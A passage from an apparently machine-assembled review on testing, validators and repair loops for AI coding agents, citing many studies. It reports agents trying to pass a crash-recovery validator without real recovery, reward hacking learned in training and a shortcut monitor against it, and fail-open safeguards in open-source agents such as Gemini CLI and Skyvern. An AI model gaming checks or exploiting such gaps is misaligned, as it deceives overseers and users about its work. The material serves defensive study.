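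A hidden suite can therefore measure a program independently only if nobody has used its results to revise that program. A harness may use the suite once to accept or reject a finished program. If the harness sends the failures back for repair, it needs a new suite to measure the revised program independently. When Li and colleagues tested SpecHarness, they gave the agents no feedback from the official tests, so those tests could still provide an independent measurement.

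### Randomized inputs and isolated execution

New tests are expensive to write, but a program can often generate new inputs cheaply. If the harness draws N independent inputs after the agent submits its work, a program that fails on a share ε of such inputs passes every test with probability

(1 − ε)^N

A function that fails on at least 0.3% of inputs has at most about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests on randomly drawn inputs. Newly drawn values would almost certainly expose the lookup-table version of roots.py.

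The calculation applies to one submission and to inputs like those the harness draws. A thousand values drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a million would almost never include one below 1, so the tests would probably miss a fault that affects only such small numbers. Repeated submissions also give a faulty program more chances to pass.

*LLM Agents as Resilience Engineers for Scientific Applications* (Nguyen, Bicer and colleagues, 2026) used randomized tests in a repair loop. Agents had to modify 16 scientific programs so that each could save its progress and resume after a crash. A separate validator ran each modified program, stopped one of its processes mid-run and restarted the program. It then checked that the program had saved its progress before the crash, that the final output matched the original program's and that resuming took meaningfully less time than starting again.

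The researchers found that agents sometimes tried to pass this validator without building real recovery. In response, they randomized the inputs so that an agent could not know the correct output in advance, and they varied the time of the crash. They also cleared data between tests and restricted what the agent could read, so it could not reuse earlier results or the original solution. Randomizing the inputs is not enough without this isolation, because an agent that can read the expected output can copy it.

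The pipeline produced a working version for 41 of the 48 combinations of program and model, with up to three attempts at each and ten rounds of revision per attempt. Agents can therefore often pass a demanding validator, but Nguyen and colleagues report no comparison with a validator that lacked the defences, so the result does not show how much they contributed. The crash in their tests always came between 50% and 80% of the way through the normal running time, so a program that saved nothing until just before the halfway point could pass, even though an earlier crash would lose almost half its work.

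### The wider argument

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, extends the sceptics' argument from single runs to model training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. If passing tests earns the reward, the model also becomes more likely to write incorrect programs that pass. An agent can therefore learn this behaviour before it is first run under a contract.

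The Qwen team argue that every validator is a stand-in for what the user wants. People often can't state a requirement until they see a result that violates it. The shop owner, for example, might not think to say that her weeks start on Monday until she sees a result that starts them on another day. The team want a validator to be practical to use at scale, faithful to the user's intent and hard to exploit, and believe that most existing methods achieve only two of the three. Unit tests scale well and are fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of the intent. Language-model judges also scale well and cover more of the intent, but a stronger model can exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and hard to fool, but there are too few of them to use at scale.

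They also distinguish wrong programs that pass because the tests are weak from passes an agent gets by exploiting information it was not meant to use. To limit this exploitation, they added a monitor that checked each training run for known shortcuts and reduced the reward when it found one. Researchers updated the list of shortcuts as new ones appeared. The table gives average results on three software repair benchmarks. The total is the sum of the two rows above it.

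| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Judged only by the total, the monitor made the model worse, but the share of passes without a flagged shortcut rose by half. However, the same monitor was used in both training and evaluation, so a model that had learned shortcuts the monitor didn't recognize would also appear to have improved.

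For long programming tasks, the team had an evaluator agent read the specification, write its own tests and score the program. Given up to four candidate versions, the best evaluator, running Claude Opus 4.7, picked the one that scored highest on the original tests 70.4% of the time. More detailed instructions helped another evaluator up to a point, but further rules then made it worse on most measures.

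The Qwen team conclude from these experiments that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so validators must develop along with the agents they judge. That claim is too broad. A validator that tests all twelve inputs of the month-conversion routine stays correct however capable the agent becomes, provided the agent cannot interfere with it. The conclusion is more convincing for large jobs, where tests cover a small part of the specification and a stronger agent has more ways to pass them.

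Experiments on short tasks give less reason for concern. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on short programming tasks with tests that let some wrong programs pass. It found a limited average effect and measured no growth in it. Its strengthened tests were also imperfect, since 1.4% of the programs they rewarded failed the simpler original tests. The study limits its conclusion to short tasks and cites SpecBench as evidence that the pressure may grow with task length.

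## Are limits on inputs and operations enforced in practice?

All three views rely on limits that the agent cannot get around, such as records it cannot edit, actions it cannot take and tests it cannot read. The systems described so far come mostly from researchers who set out to build such limits, so popular open-source agents are a better guide to ordinary practice.

### What popular agents check

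Weng and colleagues found 496 places in 40 open-source agent systems, including Codex and Gemini CLI, where the code calls a language model and acts on its reply. Of the outputs from these calls, 48% determine what the program does next or run as code. In 73% of those cases, nobody sees the output before it takes effect.

A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so the researchers needed a separate account of what each call requires. They used four agents, all running GPT-5.6 Sol:

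1. The first read the code and described the call's purpose, its inputs and how the program uses the reply. Its description had to remain true even if the developers replaced every existing check.
2. The second saw only this description and derived the contract the call needs. It could include a constraint only if it could name a failure that would occur without it, and only if the constraint rejected no legitimate reply.
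3. The third saw only the code and extracted the contract the program implements.
4. The fourth compared the two contracts.

Two researchers reviewed every expected constraint and every verdict from the comparison, and a third settled their disagreements. They also reviewed the expected constraints without seeing the code.

STORM, a system that writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests an answer of "Yes." or "No." The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic if the model replies with a lowercase "no" or refuses to answer. Counting the checks in the code would not reveal this flaw.

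The 40 systems have many checks in code but leave 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints unmet. Only 5.3% of the calls meet their whole contract, and the median call meets a third of it. Of the constraints they do implement, the systems enforce 78% in the program and leave the rest to the prompt, and 82% of the calls have a check in code both before and after.

### The recurring gaps

Ten patterns account for 99% of the 1,697 gaps. These seven cover most of them:

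| Gap | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The program doesn't check the inputs to the call | 330 | Continue sends a prompt without checking it |
| It doesn't check the content of the reply | 253 | AgenticSeek keeps a summary even if it is empty |
| It checks only part of the reply's format | 249 | STORM adds an empty section to an article |
| It treats an invalid reply as acceptable | 146 | Gemini CLI allows an action when its policy check fails |
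| It runs an action without checking that the action was on offer | 138 | Goose accepts the names of tools it didn't offer |
| Its check covers only some routes through the code | 101 | SWE-agent enforces one action per reply in only one reply format |
| It gives the model more tools than the job needs | 90 | OpenManus lets its planner delete plans |

In Gemini CLI, an optional safeguard uses a model to check whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the code allows the action. Two later safeguards would block the action if this one reported an error, but in these cases it reports an ordinary approval, so they don't block it.

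Limits on operations are especially weak. Where the expected contract called for removing a capability, the program did so in only 25% of cases. It relied on a check in code in 40% and on an instruction in the prompt in 8%, and the remaining 27% had no matching constraint. Developers protect the riskier calls, those whose output steers the program, only slightly better than the others, with 61% of expected constraints unmet compared with 66%.

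### How demanding the expected contracts are

In these figures, a constraint counts as met only if the program enforces it at the right stage, as strongly as required, and on every route through the code. For most unmet constraints, the program does check the property, but only for some values or routes. If partial coverage counted as met, the unmet share would fall from 63% to 24%.

The 5.3% is even more sensitive to the standard. The expected contracts have a median of four constraints for each job a call performs. If a program met each constraint 37% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all four only

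0.37⁴ ≈ 2%

of the time. Even a program that met 80% of its constraints would satisfy all four only 41% of the time. The low figure for whole contracts therefore adds little to the 63%, and a more demanding list of constraints would push it lower still.

The human review only partly settles whether the standard is fair. Agreement on the expected constraints was 0.95 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, a more familiar measure. Weng and colleagues explain that kappa can be low when reviewers approve nearly everything. But the reviewers, who all co-wrote the study, were judging constraints that a model had already proposed. They agreed that the proposals were reasonable, but other analysts working from scratch might have written a different list.

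The opposite bias is also possible, because the first agent saw the code and existing checks may have shaped its description. The expected contract would then resemble the program, and some of the program's gaps would be missed. Reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this, and excluding them changed the result by less than one percentage point.

An unmet constraint is one the researchers think a call needs, but the developer may never have intended to enforce it. The survey therefore shows how often ordinary agents lack suitable limits, but gives much less evidence about how often carefully built limits fail.

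### Which gaps cause harm

Weng and colleagues traced each gap by hand to the code that uses the model's reply to find out which ones mattered for security. They excluded 83%, for reasons such as a later check stopping the bad value or nothing ever using it. The remaining 290 were exploitable in principle. For 114 of these, enforcing the missing constraint would block or narrow the route to harm. These 114 came from 60 separate mechanisms, half of which they rated critical or high in severity.

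They then tested whether a real model would produce the harmful value and the program would act on it. Of the 60 mechanisms, 38 triggered, including two that needed no model. The tests used one substitute model, deepseek-v4-flash, and up to ten versions of each request, so the results show that the failures can happen but not how often they would in normal use.

Limits can fail even without an attacker. JARVIS asks a model to choose from a list of candidate tools. When the list was empty, the model invented an identifier in all five runs, and it matched a real tool the model had not been offered. In Skyvern, which operates a web browser, a policy check refused the test click every time, but the code that performs clicks never read the check's decision.

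For 15 of the 22 mechanisms that did not trigger, the model or its provider's safety layer declined to produce the harmful value. The program itself was no safer, so changing the model could remove the protection.

For each of the 38 cases, the researchers wrote the smallest patch they could that enforced the missing constraint. The patches ran from 1 to 366 lines and stopped the original exploit every time, but this is a weak test because each patch was written with that exploit in view. The patches also stopped a variant of the exploit in 35 cases, and in 23 they left no known way through. The other 15 either needed changes that a small patch could not supply, such as a judgement about meaning or stronger isolation, or still had a risk that fell outside the constraint or that the system accepts on purpose.

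Only 7% of the gaps could lead to harm, so the 63% figure greatly overstates the security risk. But the screening excluded gaps that would only cause a failed run or poor output. It would have excluded a missing check that let the shop owner's program print the wrong weekly totals, even though acceptance contracts are meant to prevent that kind of failure.

### Keeping inputs fresh and exact

An agent that uses only permitted inputs can still use them too late or change them by accident. For example, a temporary download link may work for only a few seconds, and only if every character is intact. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents handle such inputs across 33 tasks.

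Suppose a service issues an item o at time t₀, with a lifetime of τ. If the agent submits o′ at time t′, the submission is valid only if

t₀ ≤ t′ < t₀ + τ  and  hash(o′) = hash(o)

The first condition requires the item to be fresh, and the second requires it to be exact. In one example, an agent receives three links that last 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. The agent can start all three downloads in time if it begins with the 10-second link, but if it leaves that link until last, the link expires before the agent reaches it at 16 seconds. In another example, a tool cuts a link down to its 200-character limit, and the server rejects the shortened link.

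The validator reads the server's log of the requests it received and ignores what the agent writes about its work. A simulated clock keeps the timing the same from run to run. The researchers also wrote a reference solution for every task, so all 33 can be solved.

Each model attempted every task three times. The results for some of the main models were:

| Model | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% |
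| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.1% |

The best model, Opus 4.6, failed more than a fifth of its runs, but all but one of those failures came from seven tasks that it failed on every attempt. It failed only one of its other 78 runs. On the five tasks that mainly test exact copying, it passed all 15 runs. No model passed the task that required reproducing an 8,192-byte link from earlier in a conversation. Some of the other hard tasks involve long protocols between several services, and an agent can fail those without using outdated or altered data. The overall pass rate therefore understates how well the best model keeps data fresh and exact.

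Newer models are not always better at this. On the five copying tasks, GPT-5 passed 12 of 15 runs, GPT-5.1 passed 7 and GPT-5.2 passed 13. A company that moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 could have seen a working process start to fail with no change to its own code. (The test included no Claude model newer than Opus 4.6 and no GPT model newer than GPT-5.2, so the current ones may do better.)

Telling the agent which rule it had broken made little difference when Wang and colleagues reran 42 of GPT-5.1's failures. Eight succeeded with the correct hint, six with no hint and five with a wrong hint, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

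Wang and colleagues recommend that the model no longer copy links itself. The harness can store the link, give the agent a short name for it, and substitute the original when the agent uses the name. The harness can also refuse a link that has expired. They report no test of this remedy, but it should prevent copying errors as long as the harness works and the agent has no other way to send a link. The agent could still choose the name of the wrong link.

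### What an enforced limit guarantees

In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe agents that help run instruments at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. They treat the agent as an operator who will sometimes make mistakes, so they don't rely on prompts to protect the equipment. They recommend enforcing limits on movement, speed and exposure in the equipment's firmware or control software where possible, and otherwise in the code of the agent's tools.

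One of their tool servers prevents an agent from moving equipment during a scan. The control software runs only one scan or equipment change at a time, and refuses any request to move a motor while a scan is running. The agent can still read the motor's position, because readings run separately.

Du and colleagues state that this protection covers only commands that pass through this software, so it cannot stop a person or another program from moving the motor directly. They also state that it does nothing between scans, when a command takes effect immediately. The tool server never requests human approval, so the agent can move equipment without review unless the harness requests it.

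An enforced limit therefore guarantees that an effect cannot occur, whatever the model writes, if working checks block every route to that effect. SpecHarness applied this condition to closed actions. The condition is easier to meet when the agent has few routes. In the facility's system for analysing crystal data, for example, the agent that controls motors has no access to the tools that overwrite files.

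The facility's particle accelerator is harder to divide, because a single control system covers a few million channels. Most of the agents' work there is read-only. Where they may write, software checks each command against a list of allowed channels and each channel's limits. It does not yet arbitrate between agents competing for the same part of the machine, so two commands could both be within the limits and still interfere with each other.

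The limits also don't ensure that the agent chooses the right operation. At one X-ray microscope, a user asked for a detailed scan around the centre of a boundary in a sample. The agent located the boundary in overview images, fitted a line to it and requested a scan at about x = 1000, y = −2624. If it had mistaken a scratch for the boundary, its coordinates could still have been within the permitted range, and the scan would have been safe but in the wrong place.

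Du and colleagues recommend giving agents complete, tested routines instead of low-level commands. To measure an accelerator's beam, for instance, the agent selects a configuration and starts an existing routine that carries out the magnet scan. This removes many possible mistakes, but the agent can still select the wrong configuration. They also recommend that a person approve consequential or irreversible actions. Their report draws on working deployments but gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how often agents choose badly among permitted operations.

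## Do repair loops improve the output?

A repair loop gives the agent more chances to produce correct output, but also more chances to get incorrect output past the validator. Revising can also break parts of the output that were already correct.

The calculation is simplest when the agent starts afresh each time and the harness keeps the first output that passes.

### The arithmetic of independent retries

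Suppose that each attempt is right with probability 0.3, and that the validator accepts every right output and 5% of wrong ones. After one attempt, the harness has accepted a right output in 30% of cases and a wrong one in 0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5%. In the other 66.5% it tries again, and the new attempt divides in the same proportions. After N attempts,

P(accepted a right output) = (0.3 / 0.335) × (1 − 0.665^N)

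The second bracket is the chance that the harness has accepted anything, and it approaches 1 as attempts accumulate. The fraction 0.3/0.335 is the share of accepted outputs that are right. It doesn't depend on N, so retries don't make accepted outputs more reliable. With unlimited attempts, the harness would end with a right output in 89.6% of cases and a wrong one in 10.4%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew attention to this ceiling when some hoped that weak models could match strong ones by trying often enough. They generated at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, kept those that passed its original tests and judged them with a much larger test suite. Several weaker models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, even with unlimited retries.

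Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived an exact formula for the ceiling that also covers validators that reject some right outputs. The ceiling is then the chance that an accepted attempt is right.

The 5% in the example is invented, and measured rates vary widely. For tasks done in a web browser, *AgentProofBench* (2026) compared checks by programs that a model had written in advance with a model's judgement of each result. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) measured a verifier for customer-service tasks at a retailer. The last column applies each pair of rates to an agent that is right 30% of the time.

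| Validator | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Ceiling with unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 100% | 5% | 89.6% |
| Generated programs, web tasks | 77.8% | 3.5% | 90.5% |
| Model judgements, web tasks | 98.6% | 31.7% | 57.1% |
| Retail verifier | 82.6% | 39.4% | 47.3% |

The generated programs have the highest potential performance even though they reject more than a fifth of correct outputs, because a false rejection in a repair loop only leads to another attempt.

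A strict validator is much less useful when the agent gets only one attempt. Iyengar studied a model that estimated whether an agent's patches were correct, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Submitting the agent's only patch without a check resolved 32.5% of the issues. Submitting it only if the model's estimate was at least 0.5 resolved 25.1%, because the filter discarded some correct patches and the agent had no others to submit. A strict threshold became worthwhile from about four attempts.

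The validator's error rate also depends on the agent. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accept 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of weak models' accepted programs were wrong than of strong models'. Both findings can be true because a weak model writes far more wrong programs, which can make up a larger share of what passes even if the tests reject most of them. A company that changes models therefore needs to measure its validator's error rate again.

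### Tasks the agent cannot solve

The example assumed that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent has a 60% chance of solving half the tasks on each attempt and can never solve the other half. A single attempt still produces an accepted right answer on 30% of tasks and an accepted wrong answer on 3.5%, but retrying gives very different results.

| Attempts allowed | Equal tasks: right | Equal tasks: wrong | Half impossible: right | Half impossible: wrong |
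|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 3.5% | 30.0% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 7.4% | 45.7% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 88.0% | 10.3% | 48.4% | 21.7% |
| Unlimited | 89.6% | 10.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% |

On an impossible task, any output the validator accepts is wrong. The chance of a wrong acceptance after N attempts is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 5% after one attempt, 40% after ten and 92% after fifty. The agent finishes most of the solvable tasks early, so later attempts go mainly to impossible tasks, where it can only fail or have a wrong output accepted. Between the third and tenth attempts, correct acceptances rise by less than 3 percentage points, while wrong ones rise by 13.

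This assumes that the wrong attempts differ from one another. If the agent keeps writing the same wrong program, a deterministic validator will keep rejecting it.

Real tasks look more like the mixed case. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, according to Iyengar, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample. Stronger systems also fail consistently on some tasks. All 175 systems whose results Iyengar examined failed on the same 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

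The best limit on attempts then depends on how much damage a wrong acceptance does. If it does as much damage as a right one does good, the best limit in the mixed example is three attempts. If it does four times as much damage, the best limit is two. With equal tasks there is no such limit, because every extra attempt adds right and wrong acceptances in the same ratio of 8.6 to 1. Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best limit for real programs written by four models. When a wrong program did four times as much damage as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for every model, even if computation was free. When the damage was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all.

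A harness can accept a wrong program by rerunning the validator until it passes, just as it can by rerunning the agent. Some tests pass or fail at random, for example because a network connection is slow. If a wrong program has a 5% chance of passing such a test, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording every validator run, so that people can tell a pass on the tenth try from a pass on the first.

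### A fresh attempt or a repair

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) argues that to judge a repair loop fairly, we should compare it with fresh attempts that use the same amount of generated text, since a loop will usually do better than one attempt simply because it gets more attempts.

Small models can do better by starting again than by repairing a failed program. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested code models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Starting again gave the highest pass rate for the two smaller models, and for the largest it was statistically indistinguishable from the best alternative. Replacing the real test results with a placebo made no detectable difference. Showing a small model its own failed program lowered its pass rate by 6 to 7 points compared with starting again. About half of the attainable gain came by the second attempt.

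Repair compares better with fresh attempts in stronger models. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), repair matched or beat fresh attempts for three of four models on HumanEval and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. The repairs and fresh attempts used different sampling settings, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. Luo and colleagues' agents, which included current commercial models, gained 25 points between their first complete solution and the end of the run. These agents could investigate as well as revise, which a bare repair prompt doesn't allow.

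### When another revision does harm

Unlike a fresh attempt, a revision starts from a program that may already be right. Let q be the share of programs that are right now, a the chance that a revision repairs a wrong program, and b the chance that it breaks a right one. After one more revision, the share is

q_next = q + (1 − q)a − qb

The revision helps on average if it repairs more programs than it breaks, which is the case as long as

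q < a / (a + b)

Above that level, another revision does more harm than good on average. Gao and colleagues use this recursion to analyse code repair. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) had already stated it for models that correct their own answers, and showed that if a and b stay constant, the share of right answers converges to that level.

To measure a and b, Gao and colleagues took 27 short Python tasks and froze one wrong and one right program for each. A model then revised each program once, with five random seeds, which gives 135 revisions for every combination of starting program and report. Given a current report of which tests had failed, Qwen2.5-7B repaired 113 of 135 wrong programs and broke 5 of 135 right ones. So

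a / (a + b) = 113 / (113 + 5) ≈ 0.96

By this estimate, a batch in which 98% of the programs are right would lose more than it gained from another round.

However, in all five cases where a correct program was lost, the harness had wrongly counted a reply without code as a failed patch; the model had not written worse code. Without that error there would have been no losses and no threshold, so the 0.96 figure depends on the parser as much as on the model.

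### Forced revision

The results were much worse in Gao and colleagues' other main experiment, in which the harness demanded three revisions of every program, whether or not it was already right. It covered 30 tasks with five seeds each, starting from wrong programs. These are the results for the 7B model with current reports:

| After revision | Right now | Right at some point so far |
|---|---|---|
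| 1 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 85.3% |

By the end, 16% of the runs had produced a correct program and then revised it into an incorrect one. A benchmark that counted a task as solved if any revision was correct would have shown steady improvement.

The percentages also show how often the second revision repaired or broke a program. After the first revision, 123 of the 150 programs were right and 27 were wrong. The second repaired 4 of the 27 wrong programs, so a was about 0.15, and broke 26 of the 123 right ones, so b was about 0.21. These rates give a threshold of about 0.41, and the share of programs that were right after the first revision was already 0.82.

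The estimates, 0.96 and 0.41, differ even though both come from the same model with the same kind of report. One reason is that the prompt in the frozen-program experiment allowed the model to return the code unchanged, which is the right response to a correct program. Another is that the 27 programs still wrong after one revision were the hard ones, while the frozen wrong programs had not yet been through any repair. The frozen experiment also left out three tasks for which the researchers lacked a correct program. So a and b are not fixed properties of a model, and rates measured in the first round can badly overestimate those in the second.

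Forced revision alone did not cause the drop. When the report contained only pass or fail, the share of correct programs went from 70% to 70% to 72%, and it was similarly flat with no report. The replies without code may explain part of the difference, because in the frozen experiment the 7B model lost programs that way only when it had a detailed report. Gao and colleagues conclude that more rounds don't consistently help or consistently hurt.

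Stronger agents also have trouble leaving correct code alone. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly made no edit in 65.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 60.5%. An explicit instruction to edit the code reduced these figures to 56.5% and 36.5%. In a further comparison, a prompt that offered the choice to abstain or fix raised the rate from 50.0% to 72.9% for Sonnet and from 52.5% to 85.0% for GPT-5.4 mini, but it also led agents to leave broken code alone. In the equation, permission to do nothing lowers b and can also lower a.

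Extra rounds in a repair loop can leave the output unchanged. When *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) had an agent repeatedly check its own patches on SWE-bench Verified, 78% to 85% of the checks ended without any change to the code.

### Reports about an earlier version

Gao and colleagues also used the frozen programs to test what happens when a model receives a correct program along with a failure report from the incorrect version before it. They repeated the experiment with a 14B model. The table shows how many of the 135 correct programs each model broke.

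| Report the model received | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, current | 0 | 4 |
| Details of the test results, current | 5 | 4 |
| None | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 2 | 17 |
| Failure report from the wrong program | 12 | 34 |

In one task, the program shifts each letter of a message by a fixed number of places. The right shift was 4, but the old report came from a version that used 12, and the 7B model changed the shift back to 12 with all five seeds. The required outputs in the report were accurate, but they were for a different program.

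The larger model did worse with outdated reports, and the difference between its 34 and 4 was statistically significant. But neutral text of the same length also led it to break 17 programs, so part of the harm may come from having any long passage in the prompt. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between the outdated reports and the neutral text was not significant. The harm was concentrated in 12 of the 27 tasks for the larger model and 4 for the smaller.

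Showing the model the current test results did not always lead to the most repairs either. The 14B model repaired 120 of 135 wrong programs when given those results and 126 when given no report.

Checking the hash of the code would have blocked every revision based on an outdated report, preventing 34 of the 14B model's 69 broken programs. Most of the others would remain, because a hash check cannot detect needless changes. A checkpoint protected by further tests did better on the recorded revisions, where it would have blocked all 19 of the 7B model's losses and all but two of the 14B model's.

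These models are far smaller than the ones companies now use for coding, but commercial agents can make a related mistake. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects that contained an outdated file of instructions for them. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and in 17 of those 20 the project's original tests then failed. Claude Code never rewrote working code to match the file. Adding one sentence that made the agents follow the existing code eliminated the rewrites.

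### Deciding when to stop

A loop needs a rule for when to stop as well as which version to keep. Gao and colleagues used the 900 recorded runs of forced revision, including those with outdated, missing or false reports, to calculate what various rules would have accepted. Each rule accepts the first revision that satisfies it and rejects the run if none of the three revisions does.

| Rule | Runs accepted | Accepted runs that were wrong | Runs accepted and right | Mean revisions |
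|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model says it has finished | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% | 1.03 |
| It says so and the visible tests pass | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% | 1.55 |
| A separate 14B model approves | 79.4% | 4.6% | 75.8% | 1.52 |
| Further tests, unseen by the model, pass | 78.8% | 0% | 78.8% | 1.52 |
| The 14B model approves, the further tests pass and the report was current | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% | 2.27 |

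With the visible tests as a gate, the harness accepted a correct program in 77.8% of runs, compared with 70.3% without the gate, because it sent wrong programs back for revision and some came back correct. It also stopped revising once a program passed, so later revisions could not break it. This is the study's clearest evidence that repair loops can improve the output.

The zero error rates come from only 30 tasks, and Gao and colleagues calculate that the true rate could be as high as 9.5%. The further tests also have the same origin as the hidden tests used to judge the result. The acceptance rate in the last row is low mainly because the rule requires current reports, and half of the runs had reports that were outdated or missing. Without that condition, the same rule accepts 76.9% of runs, almost twice as many. The condition should reject far fewer runs in a harness that normally supplies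 current reports.

### Validators that make the same mistakes

A second validator is an obvious way to lower the rate of wrong acceptances. If each validator accepts 5% of wrong outputs and their errors are independent, both accept only 0.25%. In general, the rate at which validators i and j both accept a wrong output is

f_i × f_j + D_ij

where f_i and f_j are their separate rates and D_ij measures how much more often they err together than independence would predict.

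Gao and colleagues measured this for models acting as judges and found that, on wrong programs, the errors of Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B had a correlation of 0.64, where 0 means no association and 1 means identical errors. The sample was small, and the 95% interval ran from 0.10 to 0.94. If two validators each had a 5% error rate and their errors had this correlation, D would be about 0.030 and both would accept 3.3% of wrong outputs. For an agent that is right 30% of the time, unlimited retries would then give a right result in 92.9% of cases, compared with 99.4% if the validators' errors were independent.

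Choosing judges from different families doesn't solve the problem by itself. The errors of Qwen-14B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B had a correlation of only 0.02, but DeepSeek was a poor judge. When each judge accepted the 70% of programs it rated highest, 24% of DeepSeek's choices were wrong, compared with 4% of Qwen-14B's. When each accepted 75%, all three pairs of judges erred together more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

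A majority vote can amplify a shared mistake. Iyengar had eight model judges assess answers to mathematics problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. The final results barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same vote reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Extra votes lower the ceiling on final accuracy exactly when they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. A company can check this on a small sample of labelled work before paying for the extra votes.

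### Trials of the whole contract

Gao and colleagues then tested their rules in live runs. One trial compared an ordinary loop, which adopted every patch it could read, with a guarded loop that checked hashes, ran further tests before adopting a patch and kept a checkpoint. Both loops used the 7B model on the 27 tasks, for 540 runs in total.

| Result | Ordinary loop | Guarded loop |
|---|---|---|
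| Right programs broken | 13 of 135 | 0 of 135 |
| Wrong programs repaired | 100 of 135 | 93 of 135 |
| Runs accepted but wrong | 1 of 270 | 0 of 270 |
| Runs accepted and right | 219 of 270 | 211 of 270 |

The researchers decided beforehand that the guarded loop would succeed only if it accepted fewer wrong programs and the data ruled out a drop of more than 5 points in accepted correct ones. It met neither condition. There was only one wrong acceptance in 270, which left almost nothing to improve, and the 3.0-point drop in accepted correct programs could plausibly have been as large as 8.5 points. The difference in protection of correct programs was not significant, although it looks large, and all 13 losses came from three tasks.

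A trial on 24 real bugs from nine Python projects was even less conclusive. Four models each made 288 runs, with and without the contract and with current or outdated reports. Only 27 of the 1,152 runs ended in an accepted patch, because most used up their permitted actions first. With Qwen2.5-14B, the contract eliminated all four wrong acceptances and the only correct one.

With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the number of wrong patches accepted rose from zero to six when the contract was added, while the number of right ones stayed at three. The wrong patches had passed the gate's tests. The contract also let the harness accept a checkpoint that the agent had never submitted, so wrong patches could be accepted that way too. Two more experiments, of 576 runs each, separated the parts of the contract and varied the number of revisions, but neither found a significant effect.

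These trials are too sparse to show that such a contract is useless on real projects, but they leave its value unproven.

### What a failure message should contain

Repair depends on what the agent learns from a rejection. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) compared kinds of feedback in 50 short text adventure games. A model had four calls to submit a correct plan of up to four commands.

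In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The second command failed because the chest was already open. The basic error message was that command 1 (counting from zero) was not allowed. A fuller message also included the failed command and up to 12 commands the game would accept at that point. With this list, the model replaced the second command and won.

| Feedback | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won, Llama-3.1-8B |
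|---|---|---|
| Basic message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location and failed command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Location, failed command and permitted commands, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same, as labelled fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

The list of permitted commands accounted for nearly all of the gain, and putting the information into labelled fields added almost nothing. Extra calls did not make up for a poor message. In a subset of 15 games, raising the limit from four calls to eight produced no more wins with the basic message. With the full message, Qwen's wins rose from 11 to 12 and Llama's from 9 to 11.

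This helps explain why test results helped the small code models so little. A failed test shows where the program went wrong, but it can't list the programs that would be right. A validator can list alternatives when there are few, such as valid column or tool names, and Ray and Goyal recommend that it otherwise report only what it can determine.

A repair message can't help if the validator misses the fault. On 15 HumanEval tasks with one visible test each, Qwen's first answer always passed the visible test, so the loop never began a repair, even though one of those answers failed the hidden tests. The SpecBench runs showed that longer search has the same limit.

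### Repairs that repeat a payment

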